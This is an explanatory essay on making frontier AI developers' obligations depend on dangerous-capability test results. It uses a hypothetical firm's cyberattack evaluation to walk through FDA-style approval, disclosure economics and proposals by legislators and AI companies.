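# Tying AI Firms' Obligations to Test Results: Feasibility and Enforceability

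## What it means to tie a firm's obligations to test results

Companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are built, usually test them for dangerous abilities before release. Many proposals would make those tests binding, and some laws already require the testing. If a result passed a certain limit, the company would have to take a costly step, such as adding safeguards or postponing the release, or a government could block the release. Much of the debate borrows from how the United States approves medicines, and people often call the idea an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration.

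In an invented example, a company called Marlow has finished training a frontier model and wants to release it on 1 March. The country where it operates requires companies to test models of this size before release to see whether they can help with attacks on computer networks. The test uses forty practice networks that imitate those of hospitals, banks and utilities, and the rule sets the limit at ten networks.

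In January the model breaks into fourteen networks. Marlow sends the regulator the score and a description of how it ran the test within the required week, but it may not release the model yet. Its engineers train the model to refuse requests for attacks, add a filter, and reserve the unfiltered version for security firms whose identity they have checked. The second test measures whether a determined user can still get the model's help with attacks despite these safeguards. Testers succeed on six networks, and the rule allows two. Marlow repairs the filter, the testers succeed on only one network when they try again, and the model goes on sale on 17 May, eleven weeks late. If Marlow had released the model on 1 March as planned, the regulator could have fined the company and ordered it to withdraw the model.

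### The five parts

Marlow's delay depends on a duty to test, a duty to report, a trigger, a consequence and enforcement. The trigger is a test result that obliges someone to act, under a rule fixed in advance. For Marlow, that is any score above ten. The consequence can be a firm action, which is a costly step the developer must take itself, or a government barrier, which is a refusal, delay or restriction that a public authority imposes. Marlow faced a firm action, and a government barrier if it refused to take that action.

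Without a duty to test, Marlow can avoid the trigger by never running the test. The rule would even reward it for not testing, since a rival that tested and found fourteen would lose eleven weeks.

Without the duty to report, the fourteen stays inside the company. Marlow may well do the right thing, but no outsider could tell.

Without a trigger, the regulator receives the number and must then argue with Marlow about whether fourteen out of forty is a lot. They have that argument in February, after Marlow has announced a launch date and paid for training. Much of a trigger's value comes from setting the limit earlier, before anyone knows whom it will hurt.

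A regime that attaches no consequence to test results only provides information. Everyone would learn that the model can break into fourteen networks, but it would still go on sale on 1 March. Enforcement is perhaps the easiest part to overlook, because a rule with the other four parts looks complete on paper. Without enforcement, Marlow would have to spend money to comply but would face no penalty if it didn't.

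The trigger, the duty and the consequence can fail for unrelated reasons, so a regime with excellent tests can still fail. A trigger works only as well as the test measures danger. A duty to report is of little use if nobody can check the report, and a consequence needs an authority able and willing to impose it.

Nor does a trigger have to be a single line. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, sketched a scale with four steps:

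- Where severe harm is extremely unlikely, the developer faces no extra restriction.
- Where the assessment finds no severe risk but leaves notable uncertainty, the developer limits who may receive the model's weights (the file of numbers that determines its behaviour, and which lets anyone who holds it run the model) and watches for new evidence for a period such as twelve months.
- Where some uses are dangerous and others safe, it checks its customers' identities, forbids certain applications and monitors closely. The paper's example is an assistant that can help create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them.
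- Where the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it does not release the model, and it should consider deleting it.

Marlow's model would be on the third step. But the scale is based on "assessed risk", a judgement that draws on test results, so someone still has to decide which step a score of fourteen corresponds to.

### How developers test a model, and which models

The test that Marlow ran in January is a capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something dangerous when someone pushes it to. That may be far from what the model does for an ordinary customer. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that testers define an undesirable behaviour and then try to draw it out with largely improvised methods, including red-teaming, in which the tester plays the attacker. They called these methods immature and listed the properties that better ones should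 have. Three of these matter most for a trigger: testers should be able to apply the same test to different models, the result should depend little on the testers' discretion, and the result should strongly indicate real danger. The first matters because a regulator cannot fairly hold two companies to the same limit if they took different tests.

A raw score also has to be compared with what people could do without the model. The white paper would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above that baseline. If free software already breaks into fourteen of the forty networks, Marlow's result shows much less added risk than it seems to.

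A test result also depends on how much effort the testers make. Suppose that Marlow's testers had entered each task once and recorded the reply, and the model had broken into six networks. They then gave it hacking software, a day to work and ten attempts at each network, and it broke into fourteen. Both results are honest, but only the second crosses the limit of ten. The effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. A company can stay under the limit without falsifying anything by eliciting lazily, so a rule that sets the limit also has to cover the effort required. That effort is hard to define. Anderljung and colleagues describe elicitation as often something of an "art", and they note that users may find better techniques after release than the testers knew before it. They therefore suggest repeating a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months,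 and before any large update.

Most AI models pose no danger of this kind, so a rule needs a way to decide which models must be tested. The usual method is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a model falls under the rule. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts. The white paper proposed the threshold as a first filter, and *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for government approval of frontier models, uses it to determine which models enter the approval process. The measure is crude, since better data or algorithms can give a smaller training run the same abilities, and *Certified Safe* lists the threshold's possible inadequacy among its five major challenges. The threshold is separate from the trigger, which determines what a test result leads to.

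Developers set many of the limits now in use. A safety framework is a document a developer publishes to state which test results will lead it to take which precautions. Like Marlow's rule, it can tie a precaution to a score, but here the developer itself chooses the limit, runs the test, reads the result and can rewrite the document.

### From publication to permission

Regimes differ mainly in what happens after a test is scored. These five run from weakest to strongest, and each would treat Marlow's score of fourteen differently.

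| Regime | What happens to the score | What holds Marlow back |
|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Marlow prints it in a document that accompanies the model | The reaction of customers and the press |
| Reporting to government | Marlow sends it to a public agency | Nothing, unless the agency has some other power |
| The firm's own pledge | Marlow compares it with the limit in its safety framework and delays | Its reputation and its own resolve |
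| Outside audit | An independent auditor checks the test and whether Marlow kept its pledge | An adverse finding, or a refusal to sign off |
| Government permission | A regulator examines it and decides | Release without approval is illegal |

The first two create information, and only the later ones attach a consequence to it. A regulator that knows about the fourteen can still warn hospitals, and legislators can use the information to argue for a stricter law, but nobody has decided beforehand that either will happen. *Certified Safe* reported in August 2024 that the only federal measures in the United States were of this second kind, reporting duties under Executive Order 14110, and that no model at the time was large enough to fall under them.

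A pledge is the first of these arrangements to attach a consequence to a test result, though the company imposes that consequence on itself. An audit strengthens the pledge by having someone outside the company do the checking. On its own, an audit only provides information. It has more force when something depends on the auditor's signature, as Anderljung and colleagues say is the case for large projects in finance and construction. They say that for an audit to be useful, the auditors need experience with the newest models, access close to what a real user would have, and enough money and time. They think a shallow audit may be worse than none because it can give false assurance.

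Penalties imposed after a violation are a middle option between audits and licences. A public authority can name a company that broke the rules, fine it or bar it from the market. According to the white paper, voluntary schemes are unlikely to be enough for frontier models, and it presents such penalties as one option and licensing as a more preventive one. The argument for acting beforehand is strongest where a mistake is hard to reverse. Marlow can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied. Thieves may also take a model before release, and a company can use one internally without selling it, so the paper considers licences for development as well as for release. It supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities and where other approaches look inadequate, and it cautions that licensing the models of 2023 could have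 burdened developers out of proportion to the danger.

Government permission based on tests is called approval regulation. It requires testing and lets a regulator use the results to permit or forbid the firm's next step, which may be something other than release. Under the plan in *Certified Safe*, a company would first ask for authorisation to train the model. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, and the results would have to satisfy the list before it received a document setting out the conditions under which it may deploy the model.

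### The FDA and the origin of the proposal

*Certified Safe* outlines the FDA's procedure for drugs, the best-known example of approval regulation. A company that has found a promising compound first studies its dosing and toxicity. It then runs several phases of clinical trials, involving thousands of patients, under the agency's oversight. Next it submits a new drug application containing all the experimental results, which must show that the drug is both safe and effective. A team of FDA experts has six to ten months to decide, and inspectors can investigate the company's reported results during that time. Monitoring continues after approval. Congress first required companies to submit evidence of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze had killed more than 100 people, and it gave the agency more power in 1962.

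In this system the company carries the burden of proof. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, which argues for copying the system, recounts its most famous success. In 1960 the reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in dozens of countries, and rejected it because the company had not supplied adequate evidence of safety. That was reason enough to refuse, even though reports of the severe birth defects the drug caused did not begin to arrive from Europe until 1961. Marlow's rule has the opposite default. The company may release its model unless the score passes ten, so it can release a dangerous model if the test misses the danger. Legislators could write an AI law with either default, and the phrase "FDA for AI" does not specify which.

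Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, compared algorithms to drugs well before today's chatbots, in his 2016 conference essay *An FDA For Algorithms*. He argued that future algorithms would resemble drugs because their benefits and harms would be hard to predict and nobody would fully understand how they came about. He wanted an agency that would set standards, work on transparency, and keep algorithms that could endanger health or safety off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. His longer article of the same name, published in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017, suggested that a driving algorithm might have to match the safety per mile of a typical vehicle driven in 2012, and that the agency could approve it for highways alone.

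Accidents per mile is a sensible measure for a driving algorithm, which has a single task. But a frontier model has no single intended use, so the proposals of 2023 needed a different measure.

Proposals came in quick succession, starting with a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, as Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) reported. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted an agency to license the most capable systems and named "specific tests that a model has to pass". The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, later quoted his testimony in its survey of the idea. Senator Lindsey Graham argued for a licence that the agency could revoke, and Altman agreed. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* also records that Christina Montgomery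 of IBM did not think a new agency was needed, though she allowed that some tools might require a licence.

Marcus (2023) made the idea more specific that June in his written answers, *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company planning a large-scale release would submit a safety case, an argument that its system is safe enough. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research releases would need little more than registration. Examiners would therefore decide by judgement, whereas Altman's version relied on a pass mark. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, with its four steps and its option of a licence, followed in July.

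Critics objected just as quickly. The AI Now Institute's survey quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". The survey also warns that certification could become a box-ticking exercise. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell have since questioned whether AI meets the conditions that approval regulation needs.

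Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley brought the proposal closest to legislation when they announced a bipartisan framework on 8 September 2023. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. The framework would have an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing and the reporting of harmful incidents, and the body could audit it. The framework includes most of the five parts in some form but lacks the trigger, perhaps because it is only five paragraphs long. It requires a testing programme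 but names no test result that would make a company lose its licence. Under those terms alone, Marlow's model could still go on sale on 1 March even if it broke into all forty networks.

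## The case for and against mandatory testing, with the economic models

Marlow would probably test its model even if no law required it, because a company wants to know what it is selling. Advocates of mandatory testing accept this but argue that a company has less reason to test than the public has to want the tests, and that its reasons are weakest when a bad result would harm it most.

### Why companies may test too little

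Marlow's engineers know in January that the model can break into fourteen networks, but the hospitals that run such networks have no way to find out. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), American regulators often learn of problems with AI systems from the press, outside researchers, whistleblowers and complaints, long after the harm.

The hospitals aren't Marlow's customers either. Someone else buys access to the model and uses it against them. A buyer who dislikes a product's risks will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to reduce those risks, but the seller lacks that incentive when the risks fall on a third party. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that employers and banks often use the everyday AI systems they buy on people who had no say in the purchase.

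Competition adds to the problem. If Marlow tests and a rival doesn't, the rival gains eleven weeks of sales. Every company might prefer that all of them test, but none wants to be the only one that does. A legal duty removes this disadvantage, at least among companies the law can reach, while a voluntary scheme of the kind Anderljung and colleagues thought inadequate does not.

Testing also produces knowledge that no single company would pay for. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised the AI Now project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies produce evidence to enter the market. The whole sector benefited from that research. A good test of whether a model can attack a network would likewise help Marlow's rivals as much as Marlow, so Marlow has little reason to fund it.

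The AI Now Institute thinks drug companies comply because the FDA controls entry to the market. Large technology companies can treat a fine as "a budget line", but a drug company can't sell a drug until it satisfies the FDA. The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency for AI. It doubts that drug-style approval suits general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance, and thinks the method fits best where a company applies a model to a particular task.

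Some developers have asked for compulsory tests. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law dated 2 June, assigns the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that now tests models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

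Eight days later Anthropic proposed a stronger version. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary that takes its title from OpenAI's plan, describes Anthropic's proposal as a regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. In September OpenAI itself asked for compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, meaning tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The word "gates" suggests that a failed test would hold up a release, which OpenAI's June plan had ruled out.

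### Delay, large companies and capture

Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue that many official assessments would be out of date before they were finished. They add that each sign-off would give opponents of AI another chance to obstruct it, and that developers might leave for countries with lighter rules.

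Advocates answer by narrowing the duty. A compute threshold exempts most models, and under OpenAI's plan the law would state when a new version needs another evaluation. The deadline also limits the delay, but Khan points out that if CAISI has too few testers, it will miss deadlines and models will go on sale without an evaluation. With a small CAISI, Congress can't fully protect both companies from a slow agency and the public from unevaluated models.

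The worry that developers will leave is central to *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper by a physicist and former US Department of Energy official. Koonin writes that supervisors have power over banks because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. But an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread out its operations or publish its model openly. American regulators also have no authority over the many developers in other countries, so rules that slow only Western companies may hand the lead to others.

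Controlling market entry partly solves this problem. The FDA's rules apply to any drug sold in the United States, wherever the maker is based, and a similar rule for AI would still apply to Marlow if it moved abroad, for as long as it wanted American customers. Marlow could avoid the rule by giving its model away, but then it would have much less to sell. A domestic testing rule would not affect a developer that never wanted American customers.

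Compliance is also a heavier burden for a start-up than for a large company. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, recalls that economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, since established companies have often welcomed regulation that keeps competitors out. Thierer and Chilson likewise expect companies that help write the first rules to benefit from their rivals' higher costs. OpenAI's plan again relies on narrow targeting. Khan replies that the evaluations and audits would still act as a tollbooth when a start-up reaches the frontier, and that the cost depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, neither of which the plan settles. The AI Now Institute concedes that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition among drug companies. If the government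 paid for the tests, much of that cost would disappear, though a start-up might still find the delay harder to survive.

Critics also fear capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Thierer and Chilson think the risk is highest for an agency that regulates a single industry, because the agency and the industry both prefer not to be disrupted. The FDA is a partial example. According to the AI Now Institute, drug companies' fees help pay for the FDA's reviews, and the agency must regularly submit its budget to those companies. An AI regulator would also depend on the industry for knowledge. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would work with developers and others on ways to measure how far AI speeds up its own development. Khan warns that an agency which keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the party with the most technical skill. Khan's remedy is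 the usual procedure for American regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposed change, takes comments and gives reasons. This protects against capture but adds to the delay that critics also complain about, and it does less to stop politicians from misusing the power to hold up a release.

### False assurance, lawsuits and rules on use

Lyons thinks a government certificate would mislead people. Unlike a drug, which has fixed chemical properties, a language model responds to a nearly unlimited range of requests. Developers still can't stop their own models from making things up, so he doubts that an official programme could certify a model as safe. Koonin also expects safety tests to be ineffective as a condition of release, because the risks are broad, models have many uses and the technology changes quickly.

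This argument against certificates of general safety is hard to rebut, but a rule that triggers obligations based on test results needs less evidence. When Marlow's model breaks into fourteen practice networks, the result shows that it has a specific ability, whatever else it may do. If it had broken into none, testers would have learned less, because better elicitation might have revealed the ability. A rule can therefore impose obligations after a bad result without guaranteeing that models that pass are safe. It would also have to forbid the company from advertising a pass as proof of safety.

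Lyons would rather rely on reputation and the courts. Companies would test to avoid scandals and lawsuits, each case would show which designs cause injury, and industry standards would develop from the cases. He admits that this is slower and messier than licensing. His example is Anthropic, which in April 2026 kept its Mythos model from the public after its own tests showed that the model could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. No government had ordered those tests. But one company's restraint is weak evidence that a rival with less money or a weaker reputation to protect would do the same.

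Lawsuits have other limits. The AI Now Institute notes that it is hard to establish who is liable for an AI system and to prove that the system caused the harm. A court also can't take more from a company than the company owns. If a disaster would cost ten times Marlow's value, the threat of a lawsuit deters Marlow no more than it would if the disaster cost just enough to bankrupt it. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks for federal testing that prevents harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Testing and lawsuits can also work together, as they do for medicines, where patients can sue the maker of an FDA-approved drug.

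Thierer and Chilson also propose regulating particular uses through agencies that already understand them. The agencies for road safety, medicines and consumer products can already remove unsafe products from the market. This approach suits driving systems and diagnostic tools, and the AI Now Institute agrees that testing is most manageable there. It suits Marlow's case less well, because a criminal who asks a general-purpose model for help with an attack is already breaking the law, and no agency supervises that kind of use.

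Critics and advocates agree on more than the phrase "FDA for AI" suggests. Koonin would require frontier companies to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He also sees merit in letting examiners demand safeguards before a problem becomes a crisis. In June, OpenAI wanted compulsory tests but no government barrier. Both would have the government see the results, and much of the dispute is about what should happen after a bad result. In economic models of approval and disclosure, that choice affects a company's willingness to test at all.

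### How an approval rule affects testing

Daniel Carpenter's early model of approval regulation, published in 2004, focused on learning across different decisions. In 2007 he and Michael Ting analysed how when a company submits a product can reveal what it privately knows about the product's quality. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) describe both works briefly in *Research and the Approval Process*, then turn to the different problem of who should control the research.

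The model has a company and a regulator. A product is either good or bad, and at first neither side knows which. The company pays for the research, and everyone sees the results as they arrive. If the regulator approves the product, the company earns the same amount whether it is good or bad, while the public gains from a good one and loses from a bad one. Neither the company nor the public gets anything from a rejected product, and delay reduces the value of approval.

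In this model, the company tests only to persuade the regulator. If it could sell without approval, it would have no reason to pay for research, so the regulator's veto gives it a reason to test. This conclusion depends on the regulator seeing all the test results, because a company that could hide bad ones could persuade the regulator more cheaply.

How much a company tests its AI models depends on who decides when the evidence is enough. Suppose that 60 of 100 models are safe and 40 are dangerous, and that nobody can tell which are which without tests. Suppose also that approving a dangerous model does four times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. For the regulator, the expected good and harm of approving a model are then equal when it is 80% likely to be safe, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4.

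If tests are free and the company chooses when to stop, it will test each model until the evidence shows either an 80% chance that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. It then makes one request for approval, which the regulator can only accept or refuse. All sixty safe models are approved, along with fifteen dangerous ones, because 60 out of 75 is 80%. If the regulator can instead set a standard in advance, it requires near certainty that a model is safe, and only the safe models pass.

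When tests cost money, the company gives up on an AI model whose prospects look poor. Suppose the regulator approves the model once the probability that it is safe reaches 80%, and the company gives up if that probability falls to 30%. A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence might hold out for 90%, and the company would then give up sooner, at 40%, because it would expect testing to be longer and more expensive. If q is the starting probability that the model is safe, s the probability at which the company gives up and S the probability at which the regulator approves, the chance of approval is (q − s)/(S − s). In the third row of the table, that is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 60%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows the economic model.

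| Arrangement | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Safe models abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tests, company decides when to stop | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Free tests, regulator sets the standard in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Costly tests, company decides when to stop | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Costly tests, regulator can ask for more | 36 | 4 | 24 |

With costly tests, the more powerful regulator lets through eight fewer dangerous models, but twelve more safe ones never reach the market. A stronger veto leads companies to test promising models for longer and drop doubtful ones earlier. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that the regulator should hold the power when research is free and instant, but that if research is expensive or delay is harmful enough, society may do better by letting the company decide when to stop.

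It isn't obvious which case is closer to frontier AI. Delay is expensive, as Marlow found. But if a dangerous model did 99 times as much damage as a safe one does good, the regulator would break even on approval only if the probability that the model was safe were 99%. Even a company free to choose when to stop testing would then need nearly conclusive evidence. The economic model also treats safety as yes-or-no and approval as irreversible, although Marlow could still withdraw an AI model whose weights it had not released.

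One result supports fixing the limit in advance. A regulator that can always ask for more tends to ask for too much, and the company, expecting this, gives up early. If the regulator commits to a standard beforehand, it does best to choose a lower one. The company then tests more, and both sides are better off than without the commitment. Marlow's limit of ten networks is such a commitment.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

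Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can choose whether to pay to find out how much harm their products cause. Testing costs some companies more than others. The law either requires companies to disclose what they learn or lets them decide whether to disclose it, and neither rule requires them to test. Buyers don't know whether a company has tested, but they draw sensible conclusions when it discloses nothing.

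If disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good test results and hide bad ones. Buyers become somewhat suspicious of a company that discloses nothing, but they can't be sure it is hiding a bad result, because it may not have tested. If disclosure is compulsory, a company that tests can no longer hide a bad result, so knowing the result is worth less to it, and fewer companies test.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. A product is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each buyer $60 of harm. It costs nothing to make, and the values its ten million potential buyers place on it are spread evenly from $0 to $100. At its most profitable price, the product earns the company $250 million if buyers know it is harmless and $40 million if they know it is harmful. If buyers know nobody has tested it, they expect $30 of harm, and the company earns $122.5 million.

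Under compulsory disclosure, a company that tests has an even chance of earning $250 million or $40 million. The average is $145 million, which is $22.5 million more than it would earn without testing.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and half the companies test. Out of every four companies, one finds good news and announces it, one finds bad news and hides it, and two don't test. Buyers therefore expect $40 of harm from a silent company, the average of $60, $30 and $30, and a silent company earns $90 million. A company that tests earns $250 million if the news is good and $90 million if it is bad, for an average of $170 million, which is $80 million more than without testing. So a company whose test costs $50 million will run it if disclosure is voluntary and skip it if disclosure is compulsory.

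Polinsky and Shavell show that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can serve the public better, because compulsory disclosure makes full use of what companies know, while voluntary disclosure encourages them to learn more. If the government could control testing perfectly, compulsory disclosure would be better, because companies could no longer avoid learning. Real testing duties fall short of perfect control. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for thirty minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI company would exploit a similar gap if it ran the required tests but made little effort to draw out what its model can do.

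The same model gives some support to those who prefer lawsuits. If companies must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, and can afford to do so, buyers know they will be compensated and no longer need to worry about the risk. Companies include the expected cost of the harm in their prices, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory.

Polinsky and Shavell's model also assumes that the victims are buyers, but the hospitals in Marlow's case are not. Marlow's customers have little to fear from an AI model that breaks into other people's networks, so a good test result would earn Marlow little extra, while a bad one would trigger an expensive delay. Polinsky and Shavell don't model harm to outsiders, but their reasoning suggests that pairing a reporting rule with a duty to test matters even more for AI than for ordinary products.

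### Whether a company reports a bad result

Once Marlow has run the test and seen the result, it can report the fourteen and accept the delay, or hide the result and risk a penalty. Let L be the loss that reporting triggers, q the chance that the regulator discovers a hidden result, and F the penalty. A company that cares only about its expected losses will report if

L ≤ qF

Suppose the eleven-week delay costs Marlow $500 million and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of discovering the truth. The penalty must then be at least $2 billion to deter misreporting. If the law caps it at $600 million, the chance of discovery must exceed 83%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a penalty larger than the cost of the delay can still fail to deter. A legislature that won't raise the fine has to fund better detection or reduce the cost of honest reporting by replacing the delay with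 a milder consequence.

The formula assumes that a company that hides a result and gets caught pays the fine but escapes the delay. A regulator could impose both. Hiding the result would then cost q(F + L) on average. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, a fine of $1.5 billion would be enough. With a $600 million fine, the chance of discovery would need to be about 45%.

It also omits several things that matter to real companies:

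- **Reputation.** Customers may leave a company that hid a danger. But they may also leave one that reports a danger, which makes L larger.
- **Personal liability.** The executive who signs a false report may fear prosecution far more than the company fears a fine.
- **Later approvals.** Drug companies must keep bringing new products to the FDA, and the AI Now Institute says that this makes the agency's power to refuse them a strong deterrent. A frontier developer may need approval for its next model within months.

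With a $600 million fine and a one-in-four chance of discovery, getting caught would have to cost Marlow another $1.4 billion in such losses.

The fine needed to deter a company from skipping the test can be much smaller than the fine needed to deter it from lying about the result. A missing report is easier to notice than a false one, since the regulator can see which models are on sale. Suppose that the test costs $5 million and has a one-in-five chance of a result that leads to the $500 million delay. A company that intends to report honestly expects to lose $105 million by testing. If the regulator catches nine out of ten companies that skip the test, a fine of about $117 million is enough to deter them.

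### A simulated market for AI tests

The models so far contain a company, a regulator and some buyers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer simulation with many more participants: six AI companies, an organisation that runs tests, a regulator, the media, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. The simulation runs for forty monthly rounds. Each company has six abilities, such as coding, knowledge and safety, and divides its budget between research, safety and product development. Language models made the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the investors in one set of runs, and fixed rules made them in another. The customers always followed fixed rules.

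The study examined the effect of the testing organisation keeping its questions secret. Companies can prepare for published questions, so secrecy should make scores a more accurate measure of a model's quality. For each of thirteen tests, the study compared a company's score with how well its model satisfied the customers whose needs the test most closely matched.

In ten runs with language models, making all the tests secret shrank the average gap between score and satisfaction on ten tests and widened it on three, the same three in every run. In fifty runs with fixed rules instead of language models, the gap shrank on nine tests. Secrecy backfired on a test of clinical reasoning because the secret version gave less credit for knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the companies were better at because most other tests rewarded it. Scores rose although the models served customers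 no better. When the researchers gave the secret tests exactly the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. A regulator might conclude that secret questions can prevent cheating and still measure the wrong thing.

The simulation doesn't model a duty to test or report, or the internal tests companies use to decide whether to release a model. Dave and colleagues suggest studying transparency rules and audits in later work, and they say it is unclear whether their mechanism would operate under FDA-style approval. They also set by hand how much each test rewards each ability, which partly determines which gaps grow. The two sets of runs largely agree, but they use the same scoring system, so their agreement can't show that the scoring is realistic.

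In one run of the simulation, a critical incident cost the leading company 36 percentage points of market share in a single month. This resembles the loss of reputation that the reporting formula omits, but the customers left because the researchers' rules made them leave. The researchers present their results as hypotheses and say that the simulation "predicts no real market". It can't show whether a real executive with $500 million at stake would report a bad result.

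## Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for approval regulation

In the economic models of approval, the regulator sees every test, and enough testing shows whether a product is good or bad. The FDA comes fairly close to this with drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked what makes this possible and whether a regulator of frontier AI could do the same. They took no position on whether approval regulation is the best policy, even for drugs. Carpenter (2024) set out some of the arguments at greater length in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft from January of that year.

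### Why testing and the veto belong together

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing whose results a regulator uses to allow or forbid all or part of a company's next step. The January draft referred only to tests before a product goes on sale. The wider wording matters for AI because the next step might be a large training run.

Many rules that look like approval fall outside this definition. An agency that grants licences for a fee and a completed form controls who enters a market but learns little about what they sell. The FDA inspects food but doesn't generally approve each new food before sale. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report certain test results, but they didn't need permission to go ahead.

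Suppose Marlow's regulator wants testers to spend a week on each practice network instead of a day. If it can veto a release, it can announce that it won't consider results from shorter tests. Without the veto, it would have to persuade Marlow or punish it afterwards. Testing also supports the veto, because a regulator without data could only refuse products on a hunch.

The combination also changes how companies behave. As in the economic models, the veto gives a company a reason to test, and it also makes it follow the prescribed methods more closely. These experiments account for most of the cost of approval, and the decision adds very little. Drug companies earn the most from their newest products, partly because patents expire, so they also want a good reputation with the agency, which can make the next approval faster and more likely.

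### Six conditions in drug regulation

Carpenter and Ezell find six conditions that make the FDA's control of drugs workable:

1. The agency can identify the product. It approves a particular molecule, and the law defines what counts as a new one.
2. It can identify the companies. Drug research is expensive, and a company that wants a patent has to come forward and claim the molecule.
3. Tests can measure the risk. Researchers know most of the things that can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen. Trials are usually large enough for ordinary statistics to work.
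4. The agency can see that testing takes place. Companies need its clearance to study a drug in the United States, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians are involved in the trials.
5. It can see that development takes place. A secret drug is hard to sell, because health insurers pay only for listed products from recognised providers. Food supplements and home-grown cannabis show that some activity still escapes.
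6. The industry's structure supports the other five. The agency can keep track of the companies, especially those working on any one disease, and doctors help to enforce the rules.

Carpenter's draft listed a seventh condition, that the regulator can observe the results of tests as well as whether someone ran them. This requires agreed rules for turning many results into a figure the regulator can act on. Without them, a regulator could watch all forty of Marlow's attacks and still not know whether fourteen successes make the model dangerous.

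Regulation helped create several of these conditions. The FDA knows which drugs are in trials because the law requires companies to register them. Carpenter writes that it took a century or more for medical researchers to know the possible harms of most drugs and be able to attach probabilities to them. It would be unfair to expect as much of a new AI regulator, and a registration law might soon supply some of what is missing. Legislation alone can't meet the third condition, however, because requiring companies to run a test doesn't make the test predict harm.

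### Scope: the model and the company

Carpenter and Ezell group the conditions under three headings when they turn to frontier AI. The first, scope, concerns the product and the companies.

A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but people keep changing AI models. One of Marlow's customers might fine-tune the model (train it further on the customer's own data). Another might add scaffolding, software that lets a model work through a long task by itself. Either change can make the model more dangerous. Requiring separate approval for every altered version could bring the regulator thousands of applications, but requiring it for none could let a dangerous version reach the public without review.

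Carpenter points out that a regulator can miss dangers whether the definition is narrow or broad. Examiners never see some of the dangerous models if it is narrow, and if it is broad they see so many models that they give each less attention.

An unstable product also makes evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If a hospital reports in June that someone attacked it with Marlow's model, the regulator has to work out whether the report applies to the version on sale in September, a customer's altered copy or a rival's similar model.

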